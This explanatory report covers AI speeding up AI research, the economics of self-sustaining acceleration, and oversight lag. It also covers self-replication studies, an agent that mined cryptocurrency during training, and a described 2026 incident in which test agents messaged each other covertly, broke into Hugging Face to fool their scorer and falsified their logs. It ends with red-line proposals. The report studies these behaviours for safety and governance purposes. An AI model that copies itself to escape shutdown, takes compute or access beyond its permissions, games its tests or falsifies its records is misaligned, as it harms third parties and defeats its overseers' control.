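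METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current speed-up to AI. If that means 80% of the extra speed, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but it suspects other factors contributed in late 2025. Progress has sped up before without automated research. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found an acceleration on three of four measures and traced it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

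Outsiders cannot check the 80% figure. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative because it said this evidence could help other developers. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts and details of possible bottlenecks. Bot Mutiny adds that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between safety and capabilities. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

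One piece of evidence suggests that the redactions did not make the result look better than it was. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. Whether the figure reaches two matters because a doubling is one of Anthropic's thresholds. METR (2026), in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning line.

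### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues in three steps that if AI has doubled overall progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. She works at METR but had no part in its report and did not see the redacted evidence.

Models improve through better software and more training compute. If the two contributed equally before and compute keeps growing at its old rate, software progress would need to triple for the overall rate of progress to double. If software had contributed two-thirds, software progress would need to be 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for the uncertainty.

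Better software requires both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, with progress varying with the square root of each. To make progress two to three times faster, labour must then speed up four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour. Cotra estimates that researchers would need to work about ten times as fast.

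The result depends mostly on the middle step. If labour mattered twice as much as compute, the same calculation would give a factor of about three to five before the final adjustment. Cotra cites as support informal reports from Anthropic staff, who put their own speed-up at about twelve times, but METR's objection in May to self-reports applies to these too. Her tenfold estimate is also hard to reconcile with Redwood Research's view that even a fourfold speed-up was very unlikely a few months earlier, unless AI assistance improved enormously over the summer or METR's estimate is too high.

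### When does the feedback sustain itself?

A one-time doubling of speed differs from a process that keeps accelerating. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use a standard economic model of innovation to find where one becomes the other. Let *A* stand for the quality of AI software, defined as the inverse of the compute needed to train a model to a given level. By one simple measure, the cost of matching the 2019 model GPT-2, *A* rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. If *R* is research effort, then:

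growth rate of *A* = *k* × *R*<sup>λ</sup> × *A*<sup>−β</sup>

Here *k* is a constant, and λ, the return to effort, measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 0.6, doubling the effort raises the growth rate by about 52%. The other exponent, β, measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, each doubling of *A* cuts the growth rate by 29% unless effort increases.

When people do all the research, *A* can keep growing steadily only if the company keeps adding people or compute. Industries from farming to semiconductors have followed this pattern. AI changes it, because better software also supplies more research effort. If effort grows in proportion to *A*, *R* can be replaced by *A*:

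growth rate of *A* ∝ *A*<sup>λ−β</sup>

Whether doublings of *A* get faster or slower depends on which exponent is larger, because each doubling takes 2<sup>β−λ</sup> times as long as the one before. Suppose the first doubling takes six months. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, each doubling takes about 7% less time than the last, and the fifth takes about 4.5 months. With λ = 0.35 and the same β, each takes about 11% longer, and the fifth takes about 9.1 months. AI does a growing amount of research in both cases, but progress accelerates without outside help only in the first.

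Cunningham and colleagues call the first case self-sustaining acceleration and reserve "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that become infinite in a finite time. Taken literally, the first case is also an explosion, because its doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many would fit into about seven and a half years. No real quantity grows to infinity, and the exponents would change long before then. In the second case, even complete automation would not produce an explosion, contrary to I. J. Good's claim that one would "unquestionably" follow.

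*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses the same condition as a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use to judge whether an outbreak will spread. The number is the strength of the feedback divided by the rate at which progress gets harder, which here is λ/β, or 1.2 in the first case and 0.7 in the second. Improvements compound when the number is above one and fade when it is below. When it passes one depends on how a company organises its research and need not coincide with any particular level of model ability, so a test of the model alone could miss it.

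Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated how close today's systems are to self-sustaining acceleration. They calculated that this would happen if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Engineers' reports of how much AI helps them suggest a gain of about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. The shortfall is substantial, because over ten points 9% compounds to a 2.4-fold gain and 15% to a fourfold one. But the gain per point seems to be rising, and it would be higher if Cotra's estimate of the speed-up is more accurate. METR's finding also leaves open whether acceleration would sustain itself, since a company can double its pace by adopting a powerful new tool and then stay at that pace.

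### What limited compute changes

In the simple model, research effort grows as fast as the software improves. In practice, researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its research compute in 2024 for final training runs and the rest for experiments.

Suppose that labour and compute matter equally, as Cotra assumes, and that the stock of chips stays fixed. A fourfold rise in AI labour then only doubles the research effort, which halves the exponent λ. The accelerating case, with λ = 0.6, becomes a slowing one. If compute is an absolute limit, so that extra labour without extra chips achieves nothing, progress slows much more sharply:

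| Assumptions (β = 0.5, first doubling in 6 months) | Fifth doubling | Time for ten doublings, about 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.6, effort grows with *A* | 4.5 months | 3.7 years |
| λ = 0.35, effort grows with *A* | 9.1 months | 8.3 years |
| λ = 0.6, chips fixed, labour and compute matter equally | 10.4 months | 10 years |
| Chips fixed and an absolute limit | 24 months | 37 years |

The last two rows are probably too pessimistic, because developers keep buying chips and better software lets each chip do more. A given experiment needs less compute as *A* rises, but this helps less if the important experiments must use models as large as the newest ones, which keep growing.

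To find out which row is closer to reality, Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on four AI laboratories from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily labour can replace compute. The two versions of their model gave divergent answers, so it is still unclear from the historical data whether a shortage of chips would stop an intelligence explosion.

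Compute is one of several possible limits on acceleration. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a July 2026 METR note on the paper of the same name, Whitfill and Cunningham (2026) list shortages of data, training compute, experiments and the compute that runs the AI researchers. AI might also be good at improving only some algorithms. If a routine already uses half of a chip's capacity, for example, the best possible version can only double its speed. Progress could then speed up only until the easy improvements run out, much as AlphaEvolve's faster routine could cut Gemini's training time only slightly. Or AI might become very good at AI research but improve little at the messier work on which the wider economy depends. Whitfill and Cunningham do not find the evidence for any of these limits overwhelming, and they conclude that nobody can rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

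Some of the limits on this acceleration may also ease as AI improves. More capable models earn more money, which developers can spend on more chips and data. This feedback loop is slower than the one through software because people have to build the chips and data centres, but it means a shortage of compute could delay an acceleration without preventing it.

### Can intelligence shorten an experiment?

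Cotra's argument for an explosion starts from METR's measurements. If AI speeds up research and the research produces better AI, next year's speed-up should be larger than this year's. She calculates that naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, though Anthropic redacted the details.

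The opposing argument is that some steps take the same time however clever the researcher is. Suppose a research cycle takes ten weeks, half for thinking and coding and half for a training run. An AI that did the thinking and coding instantly would still wait five weeks for the run, so the cycle would only become twice as fast. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Anthropic has already encountered it, as human review became the new bottleneck when Claude wrote more code. OpenAI likewise expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' effort.

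The strength of the objection depends on whether researchers can shorten the wait for experimental results. They can run many small experiments at once and use better software to make each one faster. But parallel runs don't help when each experiment depends on the result of the last, and some flaws may appear only in a full-sized model. The objection is strongest outside computing. Favaro and Clark concede that no amount of intelligence can reveal what a drug does over decades of use before those decades have passed. An explosion in AI research could therefore happen well before it affects medicine or industry.

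The word "self" is also open to objection, because all these measurements concern the laboratory kind of recursive improvement, in which people direct agents to build a new system and no program has to alter itself. METR's understanding is that AI cannot yet make highly significant and fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". The word obscures the role of the people who could still decide differently, and it also causes confusion among researchers. Whitfill and Cunningham say that some writers use "recursive self-improvement" for any feedback from models to their successors and others only for fully autonomous growth, so they prefer to ask how strong the feedback is.

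Whether AI research could speed itself up can be answered without identifying a single system that improves itself. The feedback model includes only effort, software and the difficulty of new ideas, so progress in the model speeds up or slows down in the same way whether one program rewrites its own code or a thousand people direct a million agents.

### Why speed matters to oversight

Many safeguards take a fixed amount of time. METR published its review of Anthropic's July models about 16 weeks after the date it assessed. At 1.9 times the old rate of progress, the company's models advance in those 16 weeks as far as they once did in about seven months. The review is therefore much more out of date when it appears, even if the reviewers work as fast as before. The payroll company would have the same problem if its auditors needed a month to examine each version of its agent and a new version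 arrived every two weeks.

More staff and better tools might allow oversight to keep up with a steady doubling. Self-sustaining acceleration is harder to manage, because any fixed period of review covers more and more change. Oversight would have to accelerate too, or the gap between what AI systems can do and what people can control would widen. In September, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, gave this as his reason for calling on the industry to slow down, writing that the process, left unchecked, "could outrun our ability to understand and control these systems". In the same month, OpenAI's chief scientist argued that no laboratory had solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at full speed, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

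Automation could also help the people who oversee AI. OpenAI hopes that an automated researcher will also do safety research, and Anthropic's agents did their best-documented work on a safety problem, the supervision of strong models by weak ones. But safety research has to speed up at least as much as other AI research to keep oversight from falling further behind. Agents do best where a program can check the answer, as in making code run faster, and it is harder to write a test for whether a model has hidden goals. OpenAI says that it cannot assume safety work will keep pace, and that more capable systems can become harder to monitor.

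Restricting work on one model may not slow the research overall. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models after early evidence that they might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the computing power allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%, but researchers moved to other models, which offset about 85% of the drop.

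## Have AI systems copied themselves or taken computing power without permission?

In tests, AI agents have copied themselves on request since 2024, and in May 2026 researchers reported agents that broke into other computers to do so. Outside tests, agents have diverted chips to mine cryptocurrency and hacked into a company that had no part in their work. The developers describe stolen access and computing power in these cases, but not copied models. The payroll company's agent went further, since its successor copied itself to rented servers and remained there for six months.

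### The four parts of replication

Autonomous replication means that an AI system sets up working copies of itself on other computers without human help. Outside a laboratory, it would have to manage four things:

- **Obtaining weights.** The system gets a copy of the file that holds its model.
- **Obtaining money and compute.** It pays for chips to run the copy, or takes over somebody else's.
- **Installing a copy.** It sets up the model and scaffold on the new computer and gets them working together.
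- **Persisting.** The copy keeps running while people look for it and try to shut it down.

A model cannot recite its own weights because it has no way to read them. The usual workaround, described in *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026), is for an agent with access to the computer's files to copy the file that holds the weights. Copying is easier with open-weight models, because their developers publish the weights and an agent can download them. Developers of closed models, such as Claude and GPT, keep the weights on their own servers. An agent that runs on a closed model can copy its scaffold elsewhere, but the copy still has to send every request to the developer, who can switch off the original and the copy together.

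*Self-Replicating Language Models* also investigates how a model could reproduce without copying its own file. The model writes a program that defines a new model, the code to train it, and the training text. The idea goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out that a self-reproducing machine must use a description of itself twice, first as instructions for building the offspring and then as something to copy into it. Trained offspring can differ from their parent, while a copied file cannot evolve because it is an exact duplicate. The first experiments use models with about 10,000 to 1.2 million weights, thousands of times fewer than a working agent needs.

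### Copying on request at Fudan University

*Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known early experiment, run at Fudan University in Shanghai. The researchers put two open-weight models into a scaffold and told each agent to replicate itself on the computer it was using. A trial succeeded if it ended with a copy running independently of the original. In ten trials each, Meta's Llama 3.1 succeeded five times and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 nine times, and neither model refused in any trial.

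Ten trials are enough to show that both models could do the task, but too few to show how reliably. Their true success rates could plausibly be anywhere from 24% to 76% for Llama and from 60% to 98% for Qwen. Some failures were elementary. In three trials the Llama agent did not know how to proceed, and at times it started a dummy server and treated it as the copy's model. Another agent suspected that two programs were in conflict and shut down its own model, which ended the trial.

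The paper's title says that AI systems have already crossed a red line, but many readers will object that the agents did nothing remarkable. The agents started in a folder that held their own files, on a computer with enough chips to run a copy, and they were told to make one. Copying a folder and starting the programs in it is an ordinary programming task. On this view, the experiment measured a skill that any good coding agent was bound to acquire.

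Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, write that self-replication is "not a simple copy-and-paste", because the copy has to run as a service and respond to new instructions. They also made the task harder by requiring the agent to log in to a separate virtual computer, move its files there, and work out which software was missing from a list they had deliberately left incomplete. Of 32 systems, 11 succeeded at least once in ten trials, and the best succeeded seven times. One model with only 14 billion weights, small enough to run on a good personal computer, succeeded three times. Models with higher general ability tended to do better (correlation 0.69).

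This reply shows that replication takes planning and troubleshooting, but it doesn't answer the main objection, which is that the researchers supplied the weights, login details and chips, and nobody tried to stop the copies. Both studies therefore provide good evidence about installing a copy but almost none about the other three parts. They still matter because, if small, freely available models can install copies of themselves, people have to rely on guarding weights and compute and on finding copies that escape.

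### RepliBench and the missing parts

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran broader tests in 2025 with RepliBench, whose 20 families of tasks cover all four parts of replication. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports the main result, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families when it had ten attempts at each task.

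A model that succeeds at a task only once in 15 tries, on average, has about an even chance of succeeding at least once in ten. Giving a model ten attempts is a fair test for an agent that can fail quietly and start again, as it might when it tries to rent a server. It is too generous for an agent that tries to steal weights, because the first failure could alert the developer.

RepliBench also tests the tasks separately, never as a full sequence. If an agent had a 50% chance of completing each of the four parts, and the chances were independent, it would complete all four about 6% of the time. The score of 15 out of 20 could therefore come from a system that is close to replicating or from one that would nearly always fail.

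### How strong is the evidence up to mid-2025?

In October 2026, Uuk and colleagues published a review of this evidence together with evidence on other abilities that might help a system escape control. They took eight properties from theoretical accounts of loss of control and found 19 studies that tested at least one of them. Three reviewers independently judged each study on three kinds of validity:

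- **Construct validity.** Does the test measure the property it is supposed to measure? A model that recognises a published test question may simply remember it, for example, without knowing that it is in a test.
- **Content validity.** Does the test cover the whole property? A test that hands over the weights leaves out a large part of replication.
- **External validity.** Would the result hold outside the laboratory, where there are real defences and no researcher sets the scene?

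For each kind, a study could score "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient", and the majority decided. A single "insufficient" made the study's evidence "speculative". Otherwise, a study with mostly "proceed with caution" scores counted as weak evidence for or against the property, and one with mostly "reasonable" scores counted as strong evidence. The reviewers then combined the studies of each property into a verdict. Some studies tested more than one property, so there were 25 assessments.

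| Property | What it means | Assessments | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Planning, acting and using tools independently | 3 | Weakly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | Making and maintaining copies of itself | 2 | Speculative |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Learning a wrong goal that gives good results in training | 1 | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | Changing people's minds | 2 | Weakly plausible |
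| Reward hacking | Exploiting flaws in the way developers score it | 2 | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | Resisting shutdown | 2 | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness | Knowing what it is and what situation it is in | 6 | Weakly implausible |
| Strategic deception | Misleading people in pursuit of some other aim | 7 | Weakly plausible |

The overall verdict on loss of control is "weakly plausible", a judgement about the quality and direction of the evidence, not the likelihood of losing control. No study provided strong evidence that a system had any of the properties. The only strong evidence was to the contrary, from a study that found models lacked situational awareness. The most common weakness was external validity, on which no study scored "reasonable".

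The reviewers rated replication "speculative" because their rules require that verdict when the evidence is evenly split, not because good evidence was lacking. Both studies, the second Fudan paper and RepliBench, scored "reasonable" on construct validity. The reviewers counted the Fudan paper as weak evidence for replication and RepliBench as weak evidence against it. A more generous reviewer could have reached "weakly plausible".

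The two studies' findings can both be true. Pan and colleagues found that an agent can install a copy of itself when it already has everything it needs. RepliBench, as the reviewers read it, showed that agents could not yet manage enough of the other steps needed to escape.

Uuk and colleagues stopped searching for studies in August 2025, and their review's verdicts cover only models available up to the middle of that year. They also chose studies partly for their influence, which favours striking results, so the evidence from a more representative selection might have looked even weaker. Better evidence may be unobtainable, because the most realistic test of replication would be to release a system onto the internet, which no responsible researcher would do.

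### Agents that break in to make copies

Since then, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research have tested breaking in and copying as a single task. They told agents to hack into a server and set up a complete working copy of a model and scaffold there. Each agent received a single prompt and no further human help. A run counted as a success if the copy answered requests.

Some models often refused to take part. The published success rates leave out those refusals, which matters a great deal for two of the models:

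| Model | Success when it did not refuse | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5, 122 billion weights | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6, 27 billion weights | 33% | 27% |

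The first column is the better measure of ability, while the second shows what happened when someone simply asked. In both, Claude went from rarely succeeding to usually succeeding in nine months. But only the Qwen models replicated themselves. Claude and GPT are closed models that could not access their own weights, so they installed copies of Qwen instead.

Copying the weights was harder than breaking in. The larger Qwen model gained full control of the target in 64% of runs, but found the weights it was supposed to copy in only 26%. This is some evidence that copying is not trivial, though the break-in was easy by design, because every target had one simple weakness and no defences. In some runs the agent downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, instead of copying them from its own computer, although nobody had suggested this.

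Air and colleagues then tested whether the copies could make copies. They rented four computers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India and started the smaller Qwen model on the first. It broke into the second and installed a copy, which did the same to the third, and so on. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes. The last copy was working when the researchers ended the experiment.

One unbroken chain shows that this can happen, but it doesn't show that copies would spread. In repeated trials with the larger Qwen model, the success rate fell to 9% at the second link and 6% at the third. At 6%, a copy would need about 17 attempts on average to produce one successor, so the number of copies would grow only if each survived long enough to keep trying. Each copy would also need suitable hardware. The smaller Qwen model ran on one data-centre chip and the larger on two. The researchers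 had made sure that every target had the chips it needed, but most websites run on computers without them.

The experiment covered far more of the replication process than the Fudan studies did. The agents seized computing power and installed working copies, and the Qwen models also transferred their own weights. But the researchers chose the targets, and nobody tried to find or remove a copy, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether copies would persist.

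### Would a system copy itself without being told to?

All these agents were following instructions. Air and colleagues measured the agents' ability to replicate, not their propensity to do so, but they cite two experiments on propensity. In one, Meinke and colleagues (2024) found that leading models sometimes tried to copy their weights to another server after learning that they would be replaced. In the other, which is separate from the Darwin Gödel Machine work, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models access to a system for running many programs at once. More than half of the models tried to replicate when the work put them under pressure. Starting extra copies is also a normal way to handle a heavy workload, so the models may not have been trying to escape.

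Pan and colleagues report more worrying cases, in which an agent working on an unrelated task came across signs that people intended to shut it down and successfully copied itself to another machine without being told to. In an earlier demonstration, from their first study, the copy kept running after the original stopped. That is weaker evidence because the researchers had added code that ordered the agent to replicate whenever someone tried to shut it down.

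Researchers staged all these situations. Uuk and colleagues object that tests of self-preservation depend on artificial crises in which the threat to the model is obvious. A model may be solving the problem in front of it or playing the role the scenario suggests. Unstaged incidents avoid this objection but are less well documented.

### An agent that mined cryptocurrency during training

*Let It Flow* (2025) introduces ROME, an open-weight coding agent trained partly by reinforcement learning on Alibaba's cloud servers. The agent practised in sandboxes, closed environments meant to keep its actions from affecting other systems. One morning, the cloud firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach internal networks and traffic typical of cryptocurrency mining.

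The developers first suspected a faulty setting or an outside attack, but the alerts recurred over several training runs. When the team compared the times of the alerts with the agent's records, they matched moments when the agent was using tools and running code. The agent had turned some of the training chips over to mining, and in one case had opened a connection to an outside computer that could have let someone bypass the firewall. It had not been asked to do these things, and its tasks did not require them.

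The agent therefore took compute without permission. Mining can also make money, but the paper gives no amounts and does not identify who would have received the proceeds. It reports no copying of the model. The behaviour recurred, but only in training runs that the developers had started, so the agent did not persist in the sense that matters for replication. The developers kept control of training and wrote new examples to teach the agent to avoid such actions, though the paper does not explain how they ended the mining.

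*Let It Flow* calls the mining and the outside connection "instrumental side effects" of using tools under reinforcement learning. The phrase echoes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that capable agents will tend to acquire resources because resources are useful for almost any goal. The incident is only weak evidence for that argument, because ROME's training rewarded finished tasks and it is unclear how mining would have helped with those. The agent may have been trying commands it had picked up from its training data. The incident does show that an agent took computing power for a purpose nobody had given it, and that its developers learned of this from a firewall rather than from monitoring the agent.

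### The break-in at Hugging Face

Stronger models have also escaped from sandboxes. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic's Mythos found and exploited real vulnerabilities and escaped its sandbox, but did not transfer weights or replicate. A much larger escape followed at OpenAI in July 2026.

OpenAI was testing an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. In each task, an agent has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code as proof. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off safeguards that its public products use. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible.

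Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied the agents' records for METR over six days at OpenAI's offices and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, found a way to leave one another messages in a service for installing software. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face.

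Within hours the agents had worked out how to generate the hidden code for any task, but they believed that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained it. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never built such a check. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, so that they could fool it and pass the test. The agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records that the investigators evaluated contained some falsified entries. Agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine had faked test logs for much the same reason, but within a single experiment.

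These findings are somewhat uncertain. The investigators had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to read it, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but the investigators say the text notes any other removal that was important to their conclusions.

According to OpenAI's technical report, the attacking agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, downloaded four private code repositories and gained the equivalent of an administrator's powers over one group of connected computers. They also broke into OpenAI's internal research systems, which the METR investigation did not cover. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents gained administrator-level access to part of the company's cloud infrastructure and reached credentials for several internal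 systems.

The agents used other people's computers without permission, but there is no sign that they ran copies of themselves there. OpenAI's summary of the incident mentions no copied weights, though it does not state that the company looked for any and found none. Copying would not have helped the agents pass their test. They also did not need to replicate to increase their numbers, because OpenAI launched more agents on 10 and 11 July for its own purposes, and many of these found the message board and joined in.

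What one agent gained stayed available to others, so no individual agent had to persist. On 26 June, agents took over the software service, and one of them created an account that lasted until OpenAI took the service offline on 5 July. Tests resumed on 7 July, and the next day agents found a new way to exchange messages. OpenAI notes that the model behind them had trained during the weeks when an earlier message board existed. If it learned to exchange messages then, the habit was in its weights, and shutting down the service could not remove it. Axios reports that in a separate test, another internal model similarly found material left behind by earlier agents and used it to create a new administrator credential.

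### How OpenAI regained control

OpenAI eventually regained control, but had missed several earlier chances to do so. In late May, an internal team noticed agents breaking the rules by exchanging messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test in which agents were using the software service to communicate and to reach other systems. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. In Chin and colleagues' terms, the control loop worked at the sensing stage that day but failed when people had to decide what to do.

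Monitoring failed to detect the attack while it was under way. Activity fell sharply on 12 and 13 July only because many of the agents' runs had ended, and Wijk and colleagues do not know why they ended then. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. Forlini (2026) recounts in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a worried customer, to ask whether the attackers had reached OpenAI's data. A monitoring alert on 19 July led OpenAI to discover that its own agents were responsible, and it took the first steps to contain them on 20 July.

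By most of the definitions of loss of control, this was a temporary failure, since people regained control and the damage was limited. But they did not contain the incident until nine days after the attack on Hugging Face began, even though the agents had not been trying to keep themselves running. In the Palisade test, a chain of three copies took less than three hours.

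## Where do scientists and treaty proposals draw the line?

The best-known proposals would bar an AI system from improving itself unless a person approves. Others draw the line where AI agents do most of a laboratory's research, or at particular techniques such as continuous retraining. Some draw it much earlier, at a certain size of training run. Approval requirements have the widest support, but they are also the easiest to meet as a formality. Some would allow an agent to design its own successor as long as a person signed off.

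### Lines that depend on human approval

In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing for the second of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. They included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. The meeting's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets a red line against any AI that could "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". The next day the scientists took the proposal to senior Chinese officials, who responded enthusiastically, according to the organisers' announcement, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024).

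The statement covers the creation of new systems of similar or greater ability, so it applies both to a series of successor systems at a laboratory and to a program that edits its own files. It requires human assistance as well as approval. It also concerns what a system is able to do, even if the system never does it. In Palisade's experiment, researchers told the Qwen models to copy themselves, and the models did so after one prompt without further help. On a strict reading, the statement rules out such models regardless of who gives the order.

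The scientists drew four other lines. AI systems should not seek undue power, help people design weapons of mass destruction, or carry out cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses. They also should not be able to mislead designers or regulators about how close they are to crossing the other lines, because nobody could then enforce those lines.

To keep AI systems from crossing these lines, the scientists wanted governments to register models and training runs above a certain size or ability, and to make access to world markets depend on meeting common standards. Developers would have to show convincingly that their systems would not cross a line. The scientists left the size and ability thresholds, and what would count as a convincing demonstration, to later work. They wanted that work finished before there was a meaningful risk of a system crossing a line.

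Eighteen months later, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025) asked governments to turn such lists into a political agreement on enforceable red lines by the end of 2026. The French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, a nonprofit, launched it at the United Nations in September 2025. More than 300 prominent people have signed, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The organisers wrote about losing meaningful human control instead of human extinction, because fewer people would have signed a text that mentioned extinction.

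The campaign does not endorse a particular line, but one of its examples adapts the Beijing wording to prohibit systems capable of replicating or "significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". The word "significantly" usefully exempts small changes such as the payroll agent's note about dates. But the example drops the requirement for human assistance, so authorization alone would be enough.

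The deadline has led to meetings, but the campaign's own record shows no agreement as of mid-2026. It lists six workshops in five countries and contacts with diplomats from more than twenty. For the end of the year, the organisers hoped for something more modest than the call itself: a United Nations resolution or a joint statement by ministers that would open negotiations. Even if they had fully succeeded, governments would have been holding talks in 2027, with no binding rules yet in place.

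### Two thresholds for automated research

In *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) started from the Beijing line and complained that nobody had said what counts as meaningful approval. Their proposals came from a two-day workshop with 20 participants. The group includes American and Chinese researchers, among them Xudong Pan, who led the copying experiments at Fudan University.

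A laboratory crosses their Threshold One when giving up AI agents in its software research would reduce its productivity more than laying off half its software engineers and researchers. No company will run that experiment, but a rough estimate is possible. If agents make every researcher *m* times as productive, the laboratory would do 1/*m* of its current work without them, and about half with half its staff. It therefore crosses the threshold once *m* passes 2.

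Anthropic's researchers estimated their own figure at about four in March 2026, and Cotra's estimate for the autumn was about ten. Both estimates may be too high, but they would have to be very wrong for Anthropic to still be below two.

Threshold Two concerns what agents can achieve. Agents cross it if they can rapidly improve themselves or other AI systems to catastrophic capabilities with little compute and little human assistance. Clymer and colleagues define each part:

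- "Rapidly" means within about a year.
- "Catastrophic capabilities" are enough to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people.
- "Little compute" is less than 100 times what the leading developers use for training at the time.
- "Little human assistance" is no more than a handful of people with generic technical skills.

The compute condition is much looser than it sounds, since few developers could assemble 100 times the leading training budget within a year. Clymer and colleagues propose no way to measure this threshold, and they concede that nobody may ever cross it, because software alone may not improve that fast.

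They attach two safeguards to each threshold. By Threshold One, developers should:

1. thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how their systems are trained and tested, without relying on AI systems to judge the evidence unless there is a compelling reason to trust them;
2. have tools that detect agents seriously misusing compute, for example by starting unauthorised training runs.

By Threshold Two, they should:

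3. rapidly tell their home government about any potentially catastrophic risk that emerges from AI-accelerated research, including risks from models they use only internally;
4. have security strong enough to stop outsiders, employees and AI systems from stealing critical software, including the weights.

Clymer and colleagues treat the thresholds as deadlines for preparing safeguards. They call them "communication tools, not triggers for action", so crossing one does not oblige a company to stop. In April 2025 they warned that most of the safeguards take more than two years to prepare, so a company that started then would not finish most of them before the spring of 2027. If the estimate for Anthropic is right, the company reached the first deadline before then. OpenAI still fell short of the second safeguard in July 2026, when it took more than a week to discover that its own agents had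 attacked Hugging Face.

### Banning a technique or splitting up the loop

Another approach is to prohibit methods that make self-improvement hard to supervise. In December 2025, 76 experts from 16 countries discussed red lines in a closed session at the Athens Roundtable, an annual conference on AI and the law, held in London that year. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* records the ideas that had notable support but not full consensus. One was an outright ban on AI systems updating their own weights in real time. Another was to deny advanced models direct access to the hardware they run on and to large financial or cloud services.

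The ban on real-time updates is at least concrete, but it fits today's systems badly. It would prohibit TTT-Discover, whose altered weights are used for only one problem, but would not cover the Darwin Gödel Machine or AlphaEvolve, neither of which updates its own weights. A company could also retrain an agent every night and argue that this was not a real-time update.

The participants themselves raised the more general objection that any limit will look arbitrary, because AI systems already help to train and improve other AI systems, and the process is continuous. They suggested restrictions that would tighten automatically at certain milestones, but had not yet defined the milestones.

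A Chinese commentary tries to divide up that continuous process. Huxiu's *当AI开始自己造自己* (2026), whose title means "When AI starts building itself", sets out five levels:

| Level | What the AI system does | What the commentary would require |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary help with research | Nothing extra |
| 2 | Optimises automatically towards a fixed goal | Isolation and logs |
| 3 | Forms its own hypotheses and changes its own structure | Limited resources and permissions, with outside tests |
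| 4 | Does most of the research and development | A special licence and continuous audit |
| 5 | Improves itself fully and recursively | No unsupervised development; the highest security and joint international evaluation for any experiment |

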